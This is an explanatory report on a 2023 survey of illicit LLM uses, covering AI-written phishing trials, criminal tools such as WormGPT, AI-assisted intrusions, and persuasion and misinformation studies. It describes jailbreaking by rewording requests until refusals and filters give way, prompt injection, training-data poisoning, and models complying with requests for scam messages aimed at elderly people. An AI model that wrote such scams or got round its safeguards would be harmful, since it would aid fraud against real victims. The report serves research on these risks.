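# The threats in "Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes", the 2023 survey by Maximilian Mozes and colleagues

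## What the survey set out to do and how it was made

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text or code on request. OpenAI released one, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022, and within a few months security companies, academics and police forces were describing ways to misuse it. In August 2023 Maximilian Mozes, Xuanli He, Bennett Kleinberg and Lewis Griffin posted *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, a survey of what researchers and journalists had found by then. They chose the word "illicit" because it is broader than "criminal" and so covers plagiarism, which may break no law but does breach the accepted rules of academic work.

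All four authors worked at University College London (UCL), and Kleinberg also worked at Tilburg University. UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime funded the research. Mozes was then a final-year doctoral student under Griffin and Kleinberg, according to the podcast Data Skeptic's *LLMs for Evil*, and worked on attacks that alter an input so that language software gets it wrong.

### Threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities

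Mozes and colleagues sort the literature into threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities. A threat is a harm that an LLM makes possible, either through what it generates or because someone has manipulated the model. A prevention measure is a method meant to stop a threat, and a vulnerability is a flaw in that measure through which the threat can return.

The survey's definition of a vulnerability is narrower than the usual one in computer security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Mozes and colleagues quote, distinguishes between unintended flaws in a system, intended features that attackers misuse, and mistakes by users. Mozes and colleagues include only unintended flaws in the defences. Taken literally, this means that an LLM with no safeguards has no vulnerabilities, even though it poses threats.

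A phishing email shows how the loop works. It poses as a message from a trusted sender to get the reader to open a file or give up a password. The threat is that a fraudster can get an LLM to write one. The developer responds by training the model further on human judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) so that it declines such requests, and perhaps by adding a filter that checks the output. The fraudster then rewords the request until the model stops refusing or the filter stops catching the result, which is called jailbreaking. This gives the developer a new flaw to fix.

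The survey describes earlier experiments by Kang and colleagues, who tried five malicious uses, including phishing, against OpenAI's models. Most of their attacks got past the filters. Europol, the EU's police agency, had already reported a similar test in *ChatGPT* (2023). Its experts had found a range of criminal uses for GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. When they tried them again on GPT-4, which OpenAI had meant to be less likely to produce harmful output, every one still worked.

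There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the loop ends. Mozes and colleagues cite Wolf and colleagues, who argue that any safeguard that reduces an unwanted behaviour without eliminating it leaves the model open to requests that bring the behaviour out. If they are right, RLHF can make the phishing email harder to get, but not impossible.

The loop fits some threats better than others. Mozes and colleagues discuss two vulnerabilities, jailbreaking and prompt injection. Prompt injection means feeding an LLM text that overrides or exposes its operator's instructions. Both vulnerabilities are mainly ways of getting a finished model to break its rules, which is how someone could still get the phishing email. The third stage of the loop is nearly empty for data poisoning, because neither vulnerability has much to do with how a tampered training set might get past the checks designed to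 catch it.

The threats themselves fall into six categories:

- **Fraud, impersonation and social engineering:** deceptive messages, including spear phishing (a fraudulent message written for one particular recipient), and imitation of a real person's style.
- **Malware:** harmful code, which an LLM may put within reach of people who cannot program.
- **Scientific misconduct:** chiefly plagiarism, in student essays and in research papers.
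- **Misinformation:** false news stories and social media posts, produced in volume and credible to readers.
- **Data memorization:** an LLM's retention of passages from its training text, which a user may be able to draw out again, private details included.
- **Data poisoning:** planting false or harmful examples in training data to change how a model behaves.

Fraud, malware, misconduct and misinformation arise from what an LLM writes for its user, while memorization and poisoning arise from its training data. An attacker who poisons that data attacks the LLM first and then uses it to carry out another attack.

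### Earlier classifications

Griffin had already led a similar study, a Dawes Centre project on crimes that AI might enable, which the Police Foundation, a British think tank, described in *AI enabled future crime* (2020). Caldwell, Griffin and two co-authors gathered people from universities, government, the police and business, and had them rate 18 kinds of crime by harm, profit, feasibility and how hard each would be to stop. Fabricated audio and video ranked first, and the university announced the result under the title *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). Tailored phishing and machine-written fake news were also in the top group. Participants ranked data poisoning lower because they thought trusted sources of data would be hard to tamper with. The threats section of the 2023 survey covers more research papers on data poisoning than on its other five categories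 combined.

Europol's report also came out of workshops, held with the agency's own experts after ChatGPT's release. Foo (2023), in *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook*, reported that the agency singled out phishing, disinformation and cybercrime as areas of crime. Mozes and colleagues give the same three, with "fraud and social engineering" for the first, and the name of their own opening category almost exactly matches a heading in Europol's report. Europol's experts called their list far from exhaustive and acknowledged that everything ChatGPT had told them was already on the internet. They thought it mostly saved criminals time, because a newcomer could ask follow-up questions and get specific steps without searching for them and piecing them together.

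A more systematic forerunner was *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (2022), by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, a team based largely at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It set out 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The team began with workshops and then searched the literature for gaps. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used this taxonomy as its starting framework, partly because it was among the most cited.

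The 2023 survey leaves out two distinctions that Weidinger and colleagues drew. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether anyone had yet found evidence of it in a language model. Mozes and colleagues do not label their threats this way, so one category can include both a laboratory demonstration and a tool on sale to criminals. Weidinger and colleagues also separated falsehoods that a model produces by accident from disinformation that someone deliberately uses it to produce. The survey has a single category called misinformation, which mostly covers the deliberate kind.

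Mozes and colleagues distinguished their survey from other 2023 overviews that were closer in subject. Huang and colleagues had divided the weaknesses of LLMs into inherent faults, intended attacks and unintended bugs. Mozes and colleagues say the only attacks they cover are intended ones. Gupta and colleagues had covered only ChatGPT, dealing with attacks on it, cyber offence, cyber defence, and social, legal and ethical problems. According to Mozes and colleagues, that paper drew mainly on news articles and blog posts. Their own survey maps the scientific literature, puts attacks and defences in one scheme, and updates Weidinger and colleagues' work with newer subjects such as prompt injection.

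### How the authors chose their papers and counted them

Mozes and colleagues describe their method in only a few lines. They looked for relevant work "based on the knowledge and expertise of the authors". They list no search terms, databases or exclusion rules, and they say that they cannot guarantee a complete collection. This was a reasonable way to work in a field where new papers appeared every week, but it makes the amount of space a threat gets weak evidence of how much it matters. The space may instead reflect the authors' specialities. Co-author Xuanli He, for example, was first author of two of the defences against poisoning that the survey describes.

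Mozes and colleagues counted how many of the papers they cited had passed peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They excluded papers cited only for introducing a model or dataset. Of the 36 papers on threats, 27 (75%) had been peer reviewed, compared with 20 of 42 (48%) on prevention measures and 3 of 15 (20%) on vulnerabilities. Altogether, 43 of the 93 papers (about 46%) had not been peer reviewed. The survey was itself a preprint, a paper made public without peer review.

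These figures suggest that the threats are the best-supported part of the survey. Mozes and colleagues do not break the 75% down by category, so the table below gives a new count, made for this report from their reference list. It excludes news stories, company blog posts and background papers, and counts papers from academic workshops as reviewed.

| Threat category | Research papers cited | Peer-reviewed |
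|---|---|---|
| Fraud, impersonation and social engineering | 2 | 0 |
| Malware | 0 | 0 |
| Scientific misconduct | 2 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 2 |
| Data memorization | 6 | 5 |
| Data poisoning | 21 | 15 |
| All threats | 33 | 24 |

The total of 33 papers and the 24 reviewed papers among them are each three short of the authors' counts. The most likely reason is a different view of which papers are background, and the reviewed share is similar (73% against 75%). Memorization and poisoning account for 20 of the 24 reviewed papers, so the high share for threats mostly reflects those two categories. They do not raise it much. Without them it would be 4 of 6, or 67%, but six papers are too few for a meaningful percentage.

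Even the poisoning row slightly overstates the evidence, because three of its reviewed papers, from 2004, 2005 and 2008, are about fooling spam filters and long predate LLMs. Of the five papers that Mozes and colleagues discuss in connection with poisoning instruction-tuned models, one had passed review. These models have had extra training to follow requests and are the kind most people meet in a chatbot.

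For fraud, the two research papers are a general 2018 forecast of how people might abuse AI and a preprint on spear phishing. For malware, the survey cites no research papers, only news reports and company blog posts. Europol had also used one of these, by the security company Check Point, as its example of ChatGPT producing an attack, so the agreement between the police report and the survey on this point is less independent than it looks. Mozes and colleagues had also criticized Gupta and colleagues for relying on the same kind of sources as the survey's malware category does.

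### The case for peer review

Mozes and colleagues treat the share of papers that had not been peer reviewed as a warning. They argue that work on LLM security was appearing so fast that much of what was made public was still tentative, and that it would become clear over the following months how many of the reported problems held up under review. They want the field to keep using peer review because it helps establish which threats are pressing and should be prioritized.

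In support, Mozes and colleagues cite a 2023 *Scientific American* opinion piece by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who argued that talk of AI as a threat to human existence draws attention away from harm the technology is already doing. Bender and Hanna wanted the public and regulators to rely on peer-reviewed work instead of debates about existential threats. Mozes and colleagues add that their own threats section covers some of those present harms.

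Peer review takes time, so the share of reviewed papers on each subject may reflect the subject's age more than the soundness of the work. The survey's papers on threats go back to 2004, those on prevention measures to 2011 and those on vulnerabilities only to 2019, and the reviewed share falls in the same order. News of WormGPT and FraudGPT, two tools marketed to criminals, broke in July 2023, a month before the survey came out, which was too soon for any journal to have reviewed a study of them.

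Fraud and malware are the survey's clearest examples of present harm, but they are also the only two categories without peer-reviewed research behind them. A regulator who had read only the peer-reviewed papers in the threats section in August 2023 would have learned a fair amount about poisoned spam filters but nothing about phishing emails written by an LLM.

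## Fraud, impersonation and malware

The main evidence in the survey's fraud category is one experiment involving British politicians. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models the Wikipedia articles of more than 600 Members of Parliament and had them write each MP a personalized email asking them to open an attachment. The sample emails improved noticeably from one model to the next. GPT-3 wrote an email that any constituent could have sent to any MP, while GPT-4 mentioned one Labour member's earlier career and trade-union family. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours.

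Hazell estimated that Claude, Anthropic's model, could write 1,000 such emails for $10 in about two hours. Mozes and colleagues repeat the figure but add that Hazell gives only examples of the emails and doesn't test them quantitatively. Hazell also never sent them to the MPs, so although the experiment is good evidence of what a personalized email costs, it doesn't show how many people would fall for one.

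At one cent an email, writing to 10,000 people costs $100. A fraud that earns $100 per victim recovers its writing costs if one recipient in 10,000 pays. This calculation leaves out the fraudster's other work, such as finding the addresses, getting the emails delivered and collecting the money without leading the police to the account.

Researching and writing to one person takes effort, so fraudsters have had reason to save that effort for the rich and powerful and send everyone else the same message. Hazell's larger claim is that ordinary people become worth targeting too if tailoring takes almost no effort, but this follows only if the tailored emails work.

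The rest of the category has little to do with text. Although the survey is about language models, its examples of impersonation are mostly cloned voices in phone scams and fabricated pornographic videos. Kang and colleagues had people rate how convincing and personalized machine-written scam emails were, but Mozes and colleagues discuss those ratings in their section on vulnerabilities rather than under fraud.

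### Trials on real recipients

Several groups have since sent AI-written phishing emails to real people and counted the clicks. Fred Heiding took part in two of the earliest trials. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-4's emails with ones that people had written using known persuasion techniques, and the human-written emails drew far more clicks. Later that year, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested a tool that looked up each recipient online, wrote the email and sent it without human help. Its emails drew about as many clicks as those written by human experts.

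Two universities then allowed much larger trials on their own staff. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with a communications professional. Each wrote emails that seemed to come from inside the university, and everyone in a group got the same email. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) had AI models write a separate email to each of 3,310 people and sent the rest either generic or hand-tailored emails. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) ran a smaller trial, sending AI-written emails to older volunteers in California.

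| Trial | People | Clicked AI-written emails | Clicked comparison emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails* | 112 | 30–44% | 69–79% (human-written) |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% | 54% (human experts); 12% (ordinary phishing) |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 | 12.2% | 10.9% (human professional) |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | 11% | none sent |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 10.4% (personalized); 3.7% (generic) | 24.2% (hand-tailored); 4.1% (generic, human-written) |

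The last row shows clicks as a percentage of delivered emails. The 10.0% that Czybik and colleagues report for the personalized AI emails is a percentage of all those sent.

The trials disagree about whether AI writes better phishing emails than people do, partly because the human writers did different amounts of work. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, which had 101 participants, the AI wrote a new email for each recipient, while all 25 people in the expert group received the same expert-written email. The AI and the expert tied, probably in part because the expert's email was not tailored to each recipient. With groups that small, a single click also moves the rate by four percentage points. In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, the human writers tailored 100 emails individually and got more than twice the AI's click rate. However, that trial used fairly small open models on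 the researchers' own hardware, so its result may understate what a stronger model could do.

Bethany and colleagues edited the human-written emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and personalization, so they mostly compared wording. The wording mattered less than the pretext. About 21% of staff clicked on an email that seemed to come from their supervisor, whether GPT-4 or a person had written it, but fewer than 5% clicked on a job offer. GPT-4's emails drew clearly more clicks on only one subject, glasses for a coming solar eclipse (10.3% against 6.7%).

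Czybik and colleagues provide the best support for Hazell's claim about targets. Their personalized AI emails drew about two and a half times as many clicks as generic ones, while generic AI emails did no better than generic human ones, so the gain came from personalization. However, more material did not help. Staff with the most information about them online were the least likely to click, and the researchers found that the models tended to paraphrase a detailed profile until its most revealing details were lost. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), where people rated emails instead of receiving them in their inboxes, personalization was also associated with lower suspicion. Raters found the AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails.

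Figures from the same trial improve the earlier break-even calculation. Tailoring 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, or about seven minutes each. If a fraudster pays someone $10 an hour, each email costs $1.20, and the $100 fraud breaks even at one victim per 83 emails. The AI emails cost about three cents each, which lowers the break-even point to one in 3,300. AI makes the most difference to frauds with success rates between those two figures, which would lose money with human writers but make money with AI. In a fuller analysis, Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences, provided the attacker recovers the cost of building the tool.

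Clicking a phishing link does not always lead to a loss. Of the staff who received GPT-4's emails from Bethany and colleagues, 12.2% clicked and 5.4% went on to enter data, but the trial ended there and did not measure losses. Recipients in these trials also had reasons to respond differently than they normally would. Participants in the 101-person trial had signed up for what they thought was targeted marketing, and had given their affiliation and field of work. The staff in the 2026 trial had received a reminder about phishing a week before the first emails. Heiding and Lermen told their older volunteers that they were joining a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Their 11% result is also hard to attribute to AI because they had no human-written emails for comparison.

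When Czybik and colleagues exposed the university's security systems to 3,949 of the emails, the systems flagged only one. Exempting their mail server from the university's spam filter for the trial may therefore have made little difference. An LLM may make a better filter. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 genuine ones, although 18 is far too few to show how often it would block real mail.

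Training models to refuse is at best a partial solution. Heiding and Lermen asked six leading models for scam messages aimed at older people, and GPT-5 and Claude complied least often. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one kind of request. Czybik and colleagues ran an open model privately, and a fraudster who does the same has no provider that could close the account.

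Research on fraud now also includes peer-reviewed studies, whereas neither of the survey's two papers on fraud had passed peer review. A journal published the 101-person trial as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), and the 2026 university trial appeared at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

Hazell's paper also includes a small test of malware. GPT-4 wrote a basic malicious program of the kind that criminals hide in email attachments, but Hazell cautioned that this did not show that it could design sophisticated malware. Mozes and colleagues do not mention the test in their malware category, where they rely on articles about harmful code from LLMs and on the criminal tools WormGPT and FraudGPT.

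Mozes and colleagues took the two tools as proof that cybercriminals had already adopted the technology, and wrote that it now let people who could not program produce malware and break into computers. Their sources were a blog post by SlashNext, a company that sold email security, and news stories that relied on the sellers' own descriptions. Those descriptions are evidence that someone hoped to sell the tools, but they don't show that the tools worked or that anyone had committed a crime with them.

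Sophos, another security company, examined four criminal forums for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* and found much scepticism about AI. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Users accused the sellers of WormGPT and FraudGPT of running scams. WormGPT's developers shut it down in August 2023, the month the survey came out, and one of them described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

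Some forum users did share malware they had written with AI. Sophos saw nothing novel or sophisticated in it, and noted that unskilled users often could not understand the errors in the code they got. This is evidence against the claim that AI lets people who cannot program create malware. The company warned, however, that opinions on four forums do not represent all criminals, and more capable ones may have had little reason to discuss their methods there.

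In *Malla* (2024), short for "malicious LLM applications", Lin, Cui and colleagues at Indiana University studied 14 services for sale and 198 free projects on public websites. They paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT but never received access to either. They found that two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 between July and September 2023, in 84 payments and therefore from at most 84 buyers.

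The team obtained and tested nine other services. Eight of the nine ran on OpenAI's models, and three stopped working when OpenAI retired some older models in January 2024. The share of malicious programs that would compile (turn into something a computer can run) ranged from 5% for the worst service to about two-thirds for the best. Lin and colleagues then tested attacks on two publicly documented flaws in a piece of call-centre software. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked.

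Some of the output was still dangerous. Seven programs succeeded against a deliberately insecure training system. Two security professionals examined 30 programs that compiled and got past antivirus scanners, and judged 26 malicious. A competent criminal could have picked out the useful parts, but someone who could not program, the person Mozes and colleagues had in mind, would have had trouble telling a working attack from a broken one.

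The services did no better at fraud. Lin and colleagues showed a mixture of emails to 83 people, who recognized 78% of the services' phishing emails but only 69% of those that criminals had written before GPT-3.5 came out. This was probably because 77% of the AI emails contained urgent requests for account details or similar information, compared with 30% of the older ones, and readers had learned to distrust such requests. Even so, Lin and colleagues listed seven services that had emerged on criminal forums since October 2023.

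### From writing malware to carrying out intrusions

By 2025 better evidence began to come from AI companies, which could see what criminals were doing with their models. OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks by October 2025, and reported that most were adding AI to old methods to work faster. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a case that matched the survey's prediction more closely. A criminal had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to others for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built the ransomware's working parts without the model.

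In another case from the same report, a criminal used Claude throughout a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty targets and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, although it sometimes hallucinated passwords. That same month, Google's threat researchers reported on malware that queries an LLM while it runs, including one program that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine.

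The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot inspect the accounts involved, so these reports do not show how common such crimes are. They do establish that criminals and spies had used LLMs in successful attacks, which the survey's sources on WormGPT and FraudGPT could not.

"Generating malware" still describes the ransomware case well enough, since the criminal needed code and Claude supplied it, but it is a poor description of the extortion campaign or the attacks that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. In those cases the model also helped to find a way in, work out what it had reached and decide what to do next, and any malware it wrote was one step among many. Mozes and colleagues define the threat by what a model generates, which made sense when a person had to take the output and use it. That definition also suits defences such as output filters. Filters can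 catch much less when the model is carrying out an intrusion, because many of the steps, such as listing files or logging in with a valid password, are what a company's own technicians do every day.

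## Misinformation and scientific misconduct

Mozes and colleagues could cite peer-reviewed experiments on misinformation, which they could not do for fraud and malware. They describe two, one on news stories and one on tweets, and conclude that LLMs can already produce large amounts of misinformation that readers find credible.

### Credible stories and unchanged opinions

The news stories come from Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020). *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* tested versions of GPT-2 with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and gave the team, which included its employee Brundage, early access.

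In their first experiment, Kreps and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it generate the rest. About 1,500 people each read either the original or one of 11 GPT-2 stories and rated its credibility. They rated the smallest model's stories much less credible than the *Times* article, but the two larger models' stories about as credible as the original and in one case more so.

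However, the team had selected the stories by hand, discarding the weakest after checking for language mistakes, factual errors and drift off topic. One rejected story moved from Kim Jong Un to a passage about Easter cake. Some errors remained. According to the appendix to *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, one of the smallest model's stories gave "DPRK" as the initials of Kim's father. Every story also opened with genuine *Times* sentences, which probably made it more believable.

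The second experiment had 1,506 participants and covered a more divisive subject, caravans of Central American migrants heading for the US border. The originals came from the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. Participants read an original, a GPT-2 version, or the GPT-2 version with a warning that it might be false or machine-written. People again chose the GPT-2 texts, with two coders ranking 20 outputs for quality and the team using the best. Democrats found the *Huffington Post* original most credible and Republicans the Fox one, although the team had not labelled the outlets.

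Only the third experiment tested unselected output. A simple program removed stray advertisements and unfinished sentences, and 609 people each read a different story. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant. Many readers said they could not follow the story's logic. This experiment is the survey's only evidence about GPT-2 stories produced in volume without an editor, and it had no human-written article for comparison.

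Mozes and colleagues describe all three experiments but leave out one of the main results. According to the original paper's abstract, "exposure to the text does little to change individuals' policy views". In the second experiment, no set of stories changed attitudes to immigration. Republicans still supported a border wall and Democrats still opposed it, whichever story they had read.

A reader can believe that a ship was seized, or that a caravan has reached Tijuana, without changing their mind about policy. Kreps and colleagues write that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation", at least on the topics they studied.

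The omission weakens some parts of the survey's warning more than others. Mozes and colleagues repeat the paper's two concerns that misinformation will spread further and that people will withdraw from politics as fact and fabrication become harder to tell apart. Cheap, credible text could increase the amount of misinformation without persuading anyone. The concern about withdrawal is a guess, since none of the paper's three experiments measured it. Reading the category as a warning that GPT-2 could swing opinion would contradict the paper's evidence.

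Kreps and McCain remained concerned despite their result. In a commentary for the Brookings Institution, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they pointed out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation around the 2016 US election, had wanted to entrench opinions rather than change them. Another tactic is to produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. An experiment that gives each person one story would not detect either effect.

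### True and false tweets

The survey's other experiment is by Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They used 220 tweets on 11 subjects that attract false claims, including vaccines, climate change and 5G. Half came from Twitter users and half from GPT-3, and half of each group were false. 697 participants judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person had written it.

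| Tweets | Judged correctly, by Twitter users | Judged correctly, by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 72% | 84% |
| False | 92% | 89% |

Participants were more inclined to believe GPT-3's tweets than those of Twitter users, whether the tweets were true or false. They believed 11% of GPT-3's false tweets and 8% of the users', and wrongly rejected 16% of GPT-3's true tweets and 28% of the users'. GPT-3's advantage in being believed was about four times as large for true tweets as for false ones. Mozes and colleagues mention the result for true tweets, but in a category about threats, readers can easily overlook that a health agency had more to gain from GPT-3 in this experiment than a propagandist did.

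Participants could not tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet. They thought people had written most of the tweets, including 63% of GPT-3's. By the end, their confidence in spotting AI text had dropped sharply, and Spitale and colleagues suggest that people may give up on judging information when the task seems hopeless. That would support the survey's worry about withdrawal, but the same participants became more confident that they could recognize disinformation. They were also taking a quiz about false tweets, which makes people more alert than they would be while scrolling.

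The basic finding on credibility still holds for more recent models. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants trusted fake news articles equally whether AI or people had written them, except that they trusted AI-written articles more when the articles opposed vaccines.

### Experiments that did change minds

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran, had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics, and surveyed 8,221 Americans. Of the people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who had read the original. After the researchers discarded two of the 18 GPT-3 articles because they did not make the intended point, the difference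 between the GPT-3 and original articles was no longer statistically significant.

This result is compatible with that of Kreps and colleagues because the two teams asked about different kinds of belief. One of the propaganda claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Few Americans can have had a settled view on that, though most had one on the wall itself. It is much easier to make people believe an obscure claim than to change a political commitment, and some participants may simply have been repeating what they had just read. Goldstein and colleagues also found that only 38.7% of readers thought the original propaganda trustworthy, although it had nearly doubled agreement with its claims. How credible a text seems can therefore differ from how well it persuades, as it did with GPT-2's stories, which readers found credible but not persuasive.

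Since 2025, the largest experiments have tested conversations instead of articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Across conditions, opinion moved by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Personalization, which had made a large difference to phishing, added less than half a point.

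Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate, but the most persuasive versions tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a side effect of making many claims and not the reason the models persuaded people. Someone who wants to shift opinion with an LLM may not need misinformation, and a one-sided selection of true facts would fall outside the survey's category.

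GPT-2 had not changed anyone's views on immigration, but later chatbots did. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots arguing for immigration shifted views by 0.203 scale points on average, compared with 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate. The chatbots had an advantage in this comparison, since a conversation takes longer and lets them answer objections.

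In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare, but AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more. The debaters matched the AI only after coaching, and only when it was limited to their speed and message length, so much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it can produce arguments.

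In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions as well as attitudes. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. This is fairly close to what Kreps and McCain had feared, since a campaign that gets its existing supporters to act has an effect even if it changes nobody's mind.

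### Are the fears overblown?

Two months after the survey came out, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that more misinformation would make little difference because there was already plenty, and demand limits its spread. Most people see very little of it, while a small minority seeks it out. They also expected better quality to make little difference, since crude falsehoods already satisfied that minority and skilled producers already had good tools. They thought personalization had small effects on persuasion and that a tailored message still had to reach its target.

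The best evidence for their view comes from real campaigns. Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, combined surveys of American Twitter users with records of what appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the team found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. People wrote those posts, but if the audience limited the campaign's effect, writing posts faster would not have removed that limit. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), the use of AI in the 2024 elections to convince voters of events that had not happened was also more limited than researchers had expected, although campaigns found other uses for it, including promotion and crowding out rival accounts.

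The conversation experiments are the strongest evidence on the other side, at least about how AI affects people who are already listening. A propaganda outlet has also benefited from AI. In *Evidence of AI's Impact from a State-Backed Disinformation Campaign*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. With the tools, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study shows that AI lowered the site's costs, but not that readers changed their votes.

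Another objection is that short studies miss slow effects. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) acknowledges the old argument that opinions, once formed, change slowly, but cites research on repetition as well as long-term studies of the media, including one on tabloid campaigns and Euroscepticism in England. But people chose to read those tabloids for years, and a fake news site first has to find readers who will do the same.

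Much of the dispute is therefore about attention. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that moved them by 9.4 points, average opinion across the electorate would shift by less than a tenth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call attention a critical bottleneck, because they paid their participants and it is unclear how many people would argue politics with a machine unpaid. The sceptics' case on attention is weaker than it was in 2023, as hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. But these people have chosen a company's assistant, and a propagandist would have to influence that assistant or draw them to another. Present evidence supports the view of Simon, Altay and Mercier that producing more text would not do much by itself. It gives less support to their doubts about persuasion, except those about personalization.

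### Scientific misconduct

The survey devotes one paragraph to scientific misconduct, based mainly on *Will ChatGPT Get You Caught?* (2023). For that paper, Mohammad Khalil and Erkan Er had ChatGPT write 50 essays on various topics and ran them through the plagiarism checkers Turnitin and iThenticate. The checkers reported similarity scores of 20% or less for 40 of the essays, which Khalil and Er treated as a high level of originality. When Khalil and Er asked ChatGPT whether it had written the essays, it did better than the checkers at identifying them.

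A plagiarism checker can work correctly and still give these low scores, because it looks for passages that match existing documents and ChatGPT had mostly not copied any. The student's offence is presenting someone or something else's work as their own, which text matching cannot detect.

The experiment is also about coursework. Despite the category's name, it has little to do with fabricated data, false authorship or other misconduct by researchers. Mozes and colleagues include plagiarism, whether or not it is a crime, because it is a "valid concern for the integrity of scientific practices".

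Research since then has measured how much LLMs contribute to scientific writing, but using an LLM is not in itself misconduct. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, lets authors use one to improve the language of a paper they wrote themselves, and they don't have to declare it. Scientists working in a second language can therefore use an LLM as a copy editor. It becomes misconduct when they hide a use that the rules require them to disclose, or put their names to results and references they have not checked.

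Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary*, looked for words such as "delves" that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release. They analyzed more than 15 million abstracts and estimated that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. The method does not distinguish text that an LLM polished from text that it wrote entirely, so the figure does not show how many authors broke a rule.

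Peer review is a more worrying case, because an author who submits a paper expects an expert to read it. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software, analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and classified about 21% as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so some of those reviews may have been within the rules. But it is hard to see how a reviewer who contributed nothing could take responsibility for the judgement.

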